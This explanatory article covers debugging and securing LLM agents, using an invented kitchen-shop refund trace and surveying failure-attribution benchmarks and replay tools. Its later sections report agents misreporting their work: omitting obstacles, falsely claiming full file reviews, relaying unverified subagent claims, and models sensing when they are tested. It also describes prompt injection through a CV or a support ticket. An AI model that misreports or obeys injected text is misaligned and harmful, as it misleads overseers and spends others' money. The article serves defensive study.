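# Debugging and securing LLM agents that combine tools, planning and reflection

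## What a multi-pattern agent is

A multi-pattern agent is a software system that lets a large language model choose its own next actions and combines at least two of four design patterns: tool use, planning, reflection and multi-agent collaboration. A typical example is a customer-service agent that looks up orders, plans how to handle a complaint and checks its own decision before replying. Developers combine the patterns because each adds something the model lacks on its own. The combination also makes the agent harder to debug (to find out why a run went wrong and fix the cause) and harder to secure (to limit what an outsider's text can make the agent do).

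### Model calls, context and the loop

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. In one model call, software sends the model a text, called the context, and the model returns a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model can use only the context and what training left in its parameters. For an agent, the context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, any documents the agent has fetched, and the history of the run so far. The model keeps nothing between calls, so if step 9 needs a fact from step 3, the software has to send that fact again.

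The context window is the largest number of tokens one call can take in, and quality suffers well before a run reaches that limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Part of the cause is the model's architecture, which relates every token to every other, so a context ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs. Long runs therefore need to manage their context. In compaction, a common method, a model summarises the history and the run continues from the summary in a fresh window. The summary can omit a detail that turns out to matter later, and after compaction the model is working from a different text than the full record of the run.

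After collecting 211 definitions of "agent", Simon Willison settled on this one in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He explains that the model requests an action, the surrounding code carries it out, and the result goes back into the context for the next call. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it hits a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. The code, prompts, tools and permissions around the model make up the harness. A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and results in one run. Testing an agent tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out, and a bad result can come from either.

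Many products that look like agents are really workflows. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) made the distinction that most developers now use. In a workflow, code sets the path for models and tools in advance, while in an agent the model directs the process. A refund workflow might always classify the message, fetch the order and pass both to one of three set procedures. A refund agent might follow a sequence that nobody programmed: fetch the order, find that it shipped in two parcels, search for the policy on split deliveries and ask the customer a question. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and the simplest workable design for everything else.

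### The four patterns

A pattern is a reusable way of organising model calls. The list of four comes from Andrew Ng, the computer scientist behind the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, who set it out in a series of newsletter letters in March and April 2024. *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* (Ng, 2024) illustrates the patterns' importance with results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems in a single pass and its successor GPT-4 solved 67.0%, but GPT-3.5 inside an agent loop solved up to 95.1%. These results are now dated, and they were the best of several research teams' published results, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Even so, many developers concluded from them that the arrangement of calls could matter more than the choice of model.

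Tool use lets a model act on something outside its own text. Ng's *Agentic Design Patterns Part 3, Tool Use* (2024) describes how the model writes a specially formatted string, such as one naming a web-search tool and a query. Ordinary code scans the output for such strings, runs the matching function and adds the result to the context. Asked what $100 becomes after twelve years at 7% compound interest, a model with a code tool can write the formula 100 × 1.07¹² and have a Python interpreter return $225.22. Without the tool, it would have to predict the digits. Since the model only writes requests and the surrounding code, or harness, carries out the searches, payments or deletions, the harness is the natural place for a control.

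In planning, the model chooses the steps. It breaks a goal into subtasks, works through them, and may change the list along the way. Ng's *Agentic Design Patterns Part 4, Planning* (2024) describes a live demonstration in which a research agent's web search failed with a rate-limit error. The agent switched to a Wikipedia tool that Ng had forgotten installing, and finished the job. This was a happy surprise for Ng, but the same flexibility means that developers cannot list or test in advance every path a planning agent may take.

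Reflection is a step in which a model reviews its own or another model's output so that the output can be revised. In the simplest version, which Ng described in *The Batch* (2024), the harness sends a draft back to the model with a request for criticism, then sends the draft and the criticism with a request for a rewrite. If the reviewing model can use tools, it can check the draft against external evidence, for example by running unit tests on generated code. Ng also suggested giving the critic's role to a separate agent. Without a tool or a fresh look at the evidence, the review relies only on the draft and the context, and it will repeat any error that both contain.

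In multi-agent collaboration, several agents divide the work, each with its own prompt and memory, though they may all run on the same model. Ng's *Agentic Design Patterns Part 5, Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) gives the example of a software team with an engineer, a product manager and a tester, and argues that a model does better when its prompt concentrates on one thing at a time. Google's *Developer's guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK*, written for its agent-building toolkit, claims that with specialised agents, a developer need not take apart one enormous prompt to find a bug. Ng was less optimistic about debugging, and wrote of a "cacophony" of model calls and messages between agents.

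In 2024, Ng could get tool use and reflection to work fairly reliably but found planning and multi-agent collaboration hard to predict. Models have changed a good deal since then. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes a shift from handwritten code for planning, tool use and memory to models trained to handle these themselves. The names of the four patterns are still in use (Ng built a 2025 course, *Agentic AI*, around them), but a pattern may no longer correspond to a block of code that a developer can inspect; a plan, for example, may exist only as text in the model's output.

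### A refund agent and one bad run

Suppose an online shop for kitchen goods lets an agent handle refund requests. Anthropic names customer support, including refunds, as one of two especially promising uses for agents. A model call first writes a plan. The loop then runs with tools that look up orders, search the shop's policy documents, issue refunds, message customers and close tickets. Before the agent closes a ticket, a separate model call with a reviewer's prompt checks the decision. The agent combines planning, tool use and reflection. It would also be a multi-agent system if the reviewer had its own tools and memory.

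Some of the shop's rules are written into code. For example, the refund tool rejects any amount above the price of the order. Other rules, including all time limits, exist only as text that the model has to find and apply. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests service agents on simulated retail and airline customers, divides its rules in the same way. Its tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out the baggage allowance from the policy.

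The following trace is invented.

1. **Ticket.** A customer asks for a refund on a kettle and mentions having opened it and used it twice.
2. **Plan.** The model writes: check the order, find the return policy, decide, refund if due, review, close.
3. **Order lookup.** The tool returns: one kettle, $84, paid by card, delivered 41 days ago.
4. **Policy search.** The tool returns the right document: "Unopened items: card refund within 60 days of delivery. Opened items: card refund within 30 days, then store credit only."
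5. **Working note.** The model writes: "Policy allows card refunds within 60 days. Day 41, so eligible."
6. **Refund.** The model requests $84 to the customer's card. The tool pays and returns "success".
7. **Review.** The reviewing call receives the ticket, the working note and the refund result. It returns: "Day 41 is inside the 60-day window and the amount matches the order. Approved."
8. **Close.** The agent sends the customer a confirmation and closes the ticket.

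The customer was due store credit. The model made the mistake at step 5, when it wrote a note that left out the distinction between opened and unopened goods. The search had worked, and the correct rule was in the model's context at the time. At step 7 the reviewer received the note without the policy document, so it could check only the arithmetic, which was right. The money had already been sent at step 6, so even a better review could only have raised an alarm. Yao and colleagues left self-reflection out of their own tests because a real service agent gets only one chance with each customer.

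Mistakes like the one at step 5 are common in tests. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail runs by GPT-4o, their strongest model at the time, and attributed 25% of the failures to wrong decisions about the shop's rules. They also ran an ablation, which removes one component to measure its contribution. Deleting the policy text from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's retail score only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that the model mostly relied on common sense and hardly used the policy. An agent like that can seem competent but fail when a shop's rules are unusual. On the airline tasks, whose rules are more arbitrary, the score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

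Newer models handle the retail tasks far better. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), a leaderboard, listed a best score of 91.9% in August 2026. Tasks are still difficult when the rules are spread across many documents. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a simulated bank with 698 policy and product documents, and the best of the models they tested in early 2026 completed 25.5% of tasks. Like the refund agent, the models could fail even with the right information. When they were given exactly the documents each task required, the best score rose only to 39.7%. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and also raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, but many of the agents filed the requests in the order the customer gave them.

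### What debugging and securing involve

Debugging an agent means detecting that a run failed, locating the step responsible, explaining why that step went wrong, fixing the cause, and checking that the fix holds. Detecting the failure is hard in the kettle run because its trace contains no error message and ends with an approval. Anthropic distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. Here the transcript looks fine but the outcome is a wrong payment, which someone would notice only by comparing the shop's refund records with its policy. Anthropic says that teams without systematic tests wait for complaints, but a customer who receives $84 by mistake may not complain.

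Failure attribution means identifying the step, and where relevant the agent, responsible for a failed run. The decisive step is the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed, though some failures have no such step. In the kettle run, the misreading happens at step 5, but the decisive step is step 6, because rereading the policy could still have saved the run until the payment went out. A developer can test an explanation by replay, which means restoring the recorded run to an earlier state, such as just before step 5, and continuing it with or without a change. The repair might be a clearer policy document or a reviewer's prompt that includes the source text.

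The same ticket can produce a different run each time, so a developer can only judge a repair statistically. Suppose the agent misreads the policy in one run out of four. A developer who makes a useless change and reruns the ticket three times still has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of seeing three correct refunds.

Securing an agent means protecting it against failures that someone causes on purpose. The usual attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent reads. It works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's data as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Databases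 once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from everything it has received. A customer of the kitchen shop could write in a ticket that support staff have already approved a full refund and that the agent should issue it at once. The model would receive that sentence in the same form as the shop's own rules.

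Filters for suspicious phrases help a little, but an attacker can reword a request endlessly. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, and a filter that stops only familiar wordings does little against it. David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness completely, and advises designers to assume that an attacker who injects instructions into an agent can do anything the agent's tools allow. Protection then has to come from ordinary code that restricts what the agent can do. The post cites a rule of thumb that a model handling a party's text should have only that party's privileges. This rule is hard to apply to the refund agent, whose whole job is to read strangers' messages and then spend the shop's money. The shop could require a person to approve any card refund after day 30. That would have stopped step 6 whether a misreading or an attacker caused it,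 but it would also delay refunds to customers who are owed them, such as anyone who returns an unopened kettle on day 45.

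## Why combining patterns hides the cause of a failure

The mistake in the kettle run is easy to find because the run has only eight steps and the policy text is directly above the note that misstates it. Real runs can take dozens or hundreds of steps. Planning, tool use and reflection each put distance between an error and the point where a developer would notice it, largely because of how the patterns work.

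### How an error loses its trail

Each model call's context includes the output of earlier calls, so the model treats what it wrote at step 5 as fact at step 6. The effect is stronger when the mistake is in the plan. Suppose the model had written "Confirm that the order is inside the 60-day refund window, then refund" at step 2. The order lookup would have been correct, the policy search would have found a line about 60 days, and the payment would have matched the plan. A developer who checked whether each step followed from the one before would find nothing wrong until they questioned the plan.

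*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a collection of failed agent runs called TraceElephant, points out that a badly divided task may show no symptoms until a later step fails. *AgentDebug*, a debugging framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, likewise starts from the premise that one root error spreads through later decisions, and that agents with planning, memory, reflection and tools are especially prone to this. Compaction can make the error even harder to find. If the model's summary keeps "day 41 of 60, eligible" but drops the policy text, no later call can discover the mistake from its own context.

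Reflection should catch such errors, but it can also hide them. The approval in the kettle run looks like an independent second opinion, although the reviewer had only the faulty note to go on. A reviewer that asks for changes can also remove evidence of the cause. Suppose it had told the model to mention the policy, and the model had rewritten its note as "Under our returns policy, this order qualifies for a card refund." The new note would be tidier but still wrong, and it would omit the faulty reasoning. If the harness saved only final versions, that reasoning would be lost. A rewrite can also introduce an error into a correct draft, and a developer who sees only the result would then blame the drafting step.

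A trace needs to include each call's input as well as its output. If a reviewing model wrongly approves something because it never received the policy document, a developer who sees only "Approved" may conclude that the model reviewed poorly and write a stricter prompt. With the input in the trace, the developer can see that the document is missing and add it.

Randomness also makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Models normally choose each token by sampling from a probability distribution, so an agent can fail on a ticket one day and handle the same ticket correctly the next. Developers can set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, but Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that the output of hosted models still varies. Computers round the numbers they add, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order can change with the number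 of requests a provider is processing at once. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equal tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the run then differs too. Some current models do not accept a temperature setting. Shah could replay runs exactly with a local model that handled one request at a time from a fixed random seed, but few production agents run that way.

In most of these cases, nothing crashes. A conventional program that receives the wrong kind of data often stops close to the fault, with an error message that gives the line number. In an agent, most intermediate results are text, and the next call accepts any text. The refund tool returned "success" because the payment did succeed, and $84 was within the only limit the shop had written into code. Even a real error message may not stop the run. If the policy search timed out, a planning agent might rely on what shops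 usually do and continue, much as Ng's research agent switched to Wikipedia when its web search failed.

### Compounding errors

Longer runs have more places to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single error ruins the run, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, an eight-step run succeeds about 85% of the time and a 50-step run about 36%.

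Under the same assumptions, a 50-step run contains one error on average, and about 42% of runs with any error contain at least two. A developer who finds a mistake in a long failed run therefore has no reason to assume it is the only one.

Real steps are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the success rate if p comes from short tests, because models get less reliable as the context grows and one faulty note makes further faults more likely. If reliability falls evenly from 98% at the first step to 94% at the fiftieth, about 13% of runs succeed.

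The formula underestimates the success rate when agents recover from errors. If an agent with a 2% error rate per step repairs half of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is 1%, and about 61% of its 50-step runs succeed. The formula also underestimates success when errors cluster in a few difficult tickets. Suppose one run in ten has a 20% error rate at every step and the other nine have none. The average is still 2% per step, but about 90% of runs succeed. A per-step error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent will finish its work.

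Recovery also complicates debugging because it leaves many harmless errors in the trace. An agent may search for the wrong order number, see that the name does not match and search again. If the run then fails for another reason, a developer reading the trace will find the wrong order number first, but fixing that error will not prevent the failure.

### The decisive step

One way to separate harmless errors from fatal ones is to look for the decisive step, which Chen and colleagues define formally. Write T≤t for the run up to and including step t, and C(T≤t) for the set of all feasible ways in which it could continue. Let Ω be 1 if a complete run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The decisive step t* is then

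t* = min { t : Ω(T≤t followed by T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(T≤t) }

The step t* is the earliest one from which every feasible continuation fails. The responsible agent, or module in a single-agent system, is the one that acted at t*. In the kettle run, t* is step 6 if the shop cannot take the money back.

The definition depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". A model that samples its output could write almost anything, so it could nearly always go on to notice its mistake. Taken literally, the definition therefore picks out only irreversible actions and the end of the run. If an agent searches in circles until it reaches its maximum number of rounds, the failure has no decisive step in any useful sense, but the formula still returns the last round, which doesn't explain the failure.

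Chen and colleagues make the definition more workable by taking each component's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch inventions misses it two steps later, they attribute the failure to the verifier, because the run was recoverable until then. Suppose the kitchen shop moved its review ahead of the payment and gave the reviewer the policy document. If the model misread the policy as before and the reviewer missed the error, the decisive step would now be the review. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it can mislead as a guide to repairs, since a clearer policy document might prevent the misreading.

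### When two errors combine

Searching for a decisive step assumes that one step caused the failure. Two simple cases from the redesigned shop, where the review comes before the payment, show how that assumption can be wrong.

In one case, the model writes the faulty plan about a 60-day window, and the reviewer, despite having the policy, misses the rule on opened goods. The agent then issues a refund that either a correct plan or a correct review would have prevented. Two developers could each fix a different step, see the run succeed, and reasonably claim to have found the cause.

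In the other case, the policy search returns last year's document, which allowed card refunds on opened goods for 60 days, and the model also overlooks the customer's remark about having used the kettle. Either error alone would produce the wrong refund, because the old policy allows a card refund even when the model reads the ticket carefully, and the current policy allows one if the model treats the kettle as unopened. A developer who repairs the search and reruns the ticket will see the same wrong refund, and may well conclude that the search was fine and undo the repair.

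| | Repair only one error | Repair only the other | Repair both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors needed for failure | Run succeeds | Run succeeds | Run succeeds |
| Either error enough for failure | Run fails | Run fails | Run succeeds |

Changing one thing at a time is normally good practice in debugging, but it can mislead when a run contains two errors. If the failure requires both errors, fixing either one prevents it, so each looks like the whole cause. If either error is enough to cause the failure, fixing only one doesn't prevent it, so neither looks like a cause.

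The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, can also divide responsibility for a failure among several errors. The calculation starts from a run without errors, adds the errors one by one, and records how much each addition raises the probability of failure. Each error's share is its average increase over every order in which the errors could be added.

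Suppose a failure requires both a planning error and a missed review. The probability of failure is 1 with both errors and 0 otherwise. Whichever error is added first raises the probability by 0, and the second raises it by 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each error gets a credit of ½, and the credits add up to the failure probability of 1.

When either error alone is enough to cause the failure, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so the credits are again ½ and ½. A developer cannot tell from the credits alone whether fixing one error would be enough or both need fixing. A debugging tool should therefore also display the failure probability for each combination of errors, which shows the difference and is already needed to calculate the credits.

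### Redrawing a step to see whether it mattered

The calculation so far assumes we know how the run would have gone without each error. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, an open-source tool, estimates this by experiment. It treats a run as a structural causal model, in which a fixed mechanism generates each variable from earlier ones, so a researcher can change one variable and work out what follows. At step k, the agent's state sₖ consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The language model samples an action aₖ from a probability distribution that depends on this state, and the environment returns a result oₖ. At the end of the run, a scoring function rates the outcome between 0 and 1.

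A developer can intervene on such a run in five ways: force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, switch to another model from some step onward, or redraw a step. To redraw step k, the debugging tool restarts the run just before that step and samples the same model again, leaving the agent unchanged. Repeating this many times gives the developer a distribution of outcomes to compare with the original failure.

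The original kettle run ended in a wrong refund. If the developer redraws the note at step 5, about 25% of the new runs end the same way, again assuming that the model misreads the policy one time in four. If they keep the faulty note and redraw step 6, nearly every run still fails, because the model almost always acts on its note. Redrawing step 7 or 8 makes no difference, because the refund has already been paid.

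Redrawing step 2 also lowers the failure rate to about 25%, even though the plan was sound. The new runs pass through step 5 again, and the model usually reads the policy correctly the second time. Every harmless step before the real mistake will appear to cause the failure for the same reason. Shah's "point-of-commitment" rule addresses this by selecting the latest step where redrawing has a statistically clear effect, which here is step 5. Under Chen and colleagues' formal definition, the decisive step is step 6. Both answers are useful, because work on step 5 can reduce misreadings and a control at step 6 can limit the damage.

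When a run contains two errors, the rule still identifies only one. If the failure required both, it identifies the later one. If either was enough to cause the failure, it identifies the earlier one, because redrawing the later error doesn't help while the earlier one remains. Shah therefore adds a Shapley estimate, which keeps some steps as they were, redraws the others and compares failure rates. A 50-step run has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of steps to keep, so the tool samples random orders of the steps within a fixed budget.

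To check the method, Shah built small artificial systems with known causes. In one of them, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. The estimated credits were 0.44, 0.45 and roughly 0, and their sum was 0.909, compared with 0.91 in theory. The total is below 1 because redrawn steps can go wrong again. A total of 0.91 means that each of the two steps goes wrong again 30% of the time, and both together 9% of the time. The exact credit for each of the two would be 0.455, close to the estimates. Redrawing one step at a time should give effects of 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which add up to more than the total effect of 0.91.

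These tests show that the arithmetic works when the causes are known, but not how well the tool diagnoses real agents. Its demonstrations use simulated tools, whereas replaying step 6 against the shop's live payment system would send the customer another $84 each time. Precise estimates also take many runs. Repeating each of the seven steps after the ticket 20 times takes 140 partial runs to investigate one refund, and if 5 of the 20 redrawn runs for a step fail, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is still about 11% to 47%.

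### An agent's report is not a log

The agent's own account of what went wrong would be much easier to get, but it can leave out a failure that the log contains. Ordinary code writes the log as events happen, while the model generates its summary at the end from whatever is in the context. Most agents finish with such a summary, and a busy developer may read nothing else.

OpenAI found this in its own tests in November 2026. Its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The candor of a report therefore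 depends partly on the harness, and a developer who edits a prompt may change how many failures they hear about without changing how many occur. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the similar scores on the other tests are good news. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading as this ability grows.

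The problem extends well beyond one company's models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared their final reports with the transcripts. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, and a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

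The researchers also ran six of the models with instructions to delegate work to subagents. The agents read more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete had misleading reports. In a multi-agent system, the main agent often receives nothing from a subagent except its report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." A false claim then enters the main agent's context as the faulty note did in the kettle run.

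Agents' reports from everyday programming have faults similar to those in artificial file reviews with planted defects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code skipped any block of commands that began with a comment, and every block did. The agent found the fault only after the user objected.

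Reports are easier to check when the trace is available. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the trace of the work that preceded it. On 419 reports, the detector's macro-F1 score, which balances missed problems against false alarms, was 93.06%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers gave it the trace and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. This check would not have helped in the kettle example, because the agent truthfully reported that it had paid a refund it believed was due.

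This reasoning doesn't show how often each mechanism occurs. The error rates in the refund examples are invented, and the two studies of reports counted misleading claims without tracing how many failed runs those claims caused. If most failures come from one plain misreading, a patient developer with a complete trace will usually find it, and Shapley credits are unnecessary. But if pairs of errors are common, many repairs that passed a test will have fixed only one of the two errors. To find out, researchers have to collect failed runs and work out what went wrong in each.

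## Benchmark tests: can a model name the faulty step?

Since 2025, researchers have collected thousands of failed agent runs, mostly to test whether a language model can diagnose them. In the usual test, a model reads the trace of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. The researchers compare its answer with a label, often assigned by people who studied the same trace. The named step counts as correct only if it matches the label exactly.

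Exact matching can penalise a useful answer. In the kettle run, a judge that chose the misread policy at step 5 instead of the payment at step 6 would get no credit. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because one agent may act at many steps and choosing any of them still identifies the right agent.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 126 are short, averaging about nine steps, and come from teams of agents that software assembled automatically. The other 58 are much longer and come from hand-built agents.

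A judge can read the whole trace at once, or read one step at a time and decide whether each is the error. It can also choose the half of the trace it thinks contains the error, then keep halving until one step remains. In the best results from 2025, judges named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Random guessing finds the step in about 12% of the short runs and 4% of the long ones, so these judges were little help in finding the faulty step.

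Models have improved a good deal since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reran the test in October 2026:

| Judge | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces | Right agent, short traces | Right agent, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
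| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (small, open) | 12.7% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 46.4% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 short traces and 28 long ones, so 50.8% would be 32 correct answers and 35.7% would be 10. For Claude Opus 5, the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 63% on short traces and 21% to 54% on long ones. The ranking of the commercial models therefore means little, and Opus 4.8 beat its successor on long traces by only one correct answer. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so some of these models may have been trained on its traces and labels.

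On the short traces, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters beat versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. Partly for this reason, Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently better judges. That may hold among small models, but the lowest commercial score on the short traces, 42.9%, is nearly double the best score among the seven small models in the same comparison, 22.2%.

### What small models' activations contain

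In the same study, Zheng and colleagues looked for information that does not appear in small models' output. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers trained probes on labelled traces to score every step, then chose the highest-scoring step as the answer.

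The probes did far better than the models' own answers. With Qwen 7B, a probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short traces, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. On the long traces, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The researchers then altered the model itself, a procedure they call grafting. They identified attention heads (components that pick out relevant earlier tokens) that often attended to the faulty step, and used where these heads attended to steer the components that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short traces to 30.2%. Grafting requires access to a model's internals, which developers using a closed model do not have.

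Zheng and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the models know which step failed but do not name it. Unlike the prompted models, however, the probes had learned from labelled examples, so they may instead have picked up where labels tend to fall or which phrases accompany them. Even with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe reached 36.5% on the short traces, and a model that small seems unlikely to understand the failures that well.

 

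### What helps a judge

A judge model can find the faulty step much more often when it has a complete trace. TraceElephant, a collection by Chen and colleagues, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems and records each call's input as well as its output. Their best judge for recorded traces, which could look up parts of the trace as it worked, found the decisive step in 30% of runs with the full record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% when it also lacked the description of the system. It named the right agent in 66% of runs with the full record and 54% with outputs alone. In the older Who&When traces, which record only outputs, Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of the failures.

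The judges in those tests also received the correct answer to the task, which a developer often lacks. Without it, step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspect step raised accuracy by about three points, to 33.3% when the judge also had the correct answer.

Early mistakes are especially hard to locate. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, an orchestrator makes the plan and directs a fixed set of specialists. The judge found the decisive step 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. This is consistent with a bad plan causing no visible problem until a later step fails.

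People also find the task hard. Before discussing their answers, the expert annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents. Some of a judge's "errors" are probably answers a reasonable expert would have given.

Later steps often look worse than the one that caused them. A wrong click may look harmless, while the failed searches that follow it fill the trace with error messages. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, correct for this by passing part of each later step's suspicion back to the steps it drew on. Their method gives step i the score

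S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

where Sᵢ measures how unusual the step itself looks in a model's activations. Bᵢ is an average of the later steps' scores, weighted by how much attention each later step pays to step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much suspicion passes back. With a 9-billion-parameter open model, the method found the right step in 47.6% of short Who&When traces and 34.5% of long ones, close to what Claude Opus 5 achieved by reading them. It needs no step labels to build its scores, but the researchers did use labelled traces to choose settings such as γ. It did less well on the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, at 23.2%.

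Explicit checks can also help. Microsoft's AgentRx (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives them from tool schemas, which define the inputs a tool accepts, and from the policies an agent should follow. For the kettle run, a check might require that a card refund on an opened item happen within 30 days of delivery. The payment at step 6 breaks that rule, and the developer can see which rule and facts are involved. But a model that writes the checks from the policy document could get them wrong by overlooking the distinction between opened and unopened goods, as the agent did.

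One version of AgentRx picks the critical step first and then classifies the error there. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same order with simple classifiers. The agent, step and error type were all correct in 77.5% of runs when the classifier that named the error type read only the selected step, and in 69.3% when it read the whole trace. The rest of a failed trace contains reactions to the error and good actions, which can mislead a classifier.

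*AgentDebug* sorts errors by the module where they occur: memory, reflection, planning, action or system. Its data set contains 200 failed runs that experts annotated, according to *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures. The runs come from a household text game (ALFWorld), research questions (GAIA) and simulated online shopping (WebShop). The categories suit multi-pattern agents because each points to a part that a developer can change. A faulty approval at step 7 of the kettle run would be a reflection error, and a policy search that timed out would be a system error. The faulty note at step 5 is harder to place because the model both misrepresented what it had read and made a decision from it.

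### Failures without a faulty step

All these methods assume there is a faulty step to find. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent had read the policy correctly, told the customer that a colleague would be in touch, and closed the ticket without issuing store credit. The run would contain no error message and would end with a polite reply, but the customer would not have the credit. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this a silent failure, specifically an omission, because the agent stopped while the goal was still achievable. The shop could issue the credit the next day, so no step made success impossible.

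To find out how common omissions are, Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. They applied the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state, then looked for the agent's earliest change after which those actions could no longer produce it. Of 596 failures by a small Llama model, only 66 (11.1%) had such a change. The share was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks.

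The benchmark still needed a label for every failure, so where replay found no decisive step, the researchers used the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. As a result, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs. On two other sets it was right only 15% and 41% of the time. The agent in the 15% set did more irreversible damage, so more of its labels fell earlier. Many of the runs were also very short. In the 88% set, 14 of the 34 failed runs had a single step, so the rule could not be wrong on those.

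When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures whose decisive step had been confirmed by replay, the best such rule scored 44.2%, hardly better than random guessing at 42.5%. There were only 38 of these failures, and they had few steps to choose from. The label convention also explains many of the judges' apparent mistakes. An open Mistral model scored 41% on one airline set because it looked for an early cause. It scored 85% when told that an omission is labelled at the point where the agent gives up.

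The 11.1% figure is not a reliable estimate for other agents. In a newer version of the benchmark, 63.3% of GPT-4.1's retail failures and 87.4% of its telecom failures had a decisive step. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% or 52.4%, depending on how the researchers defined a recoverable state.

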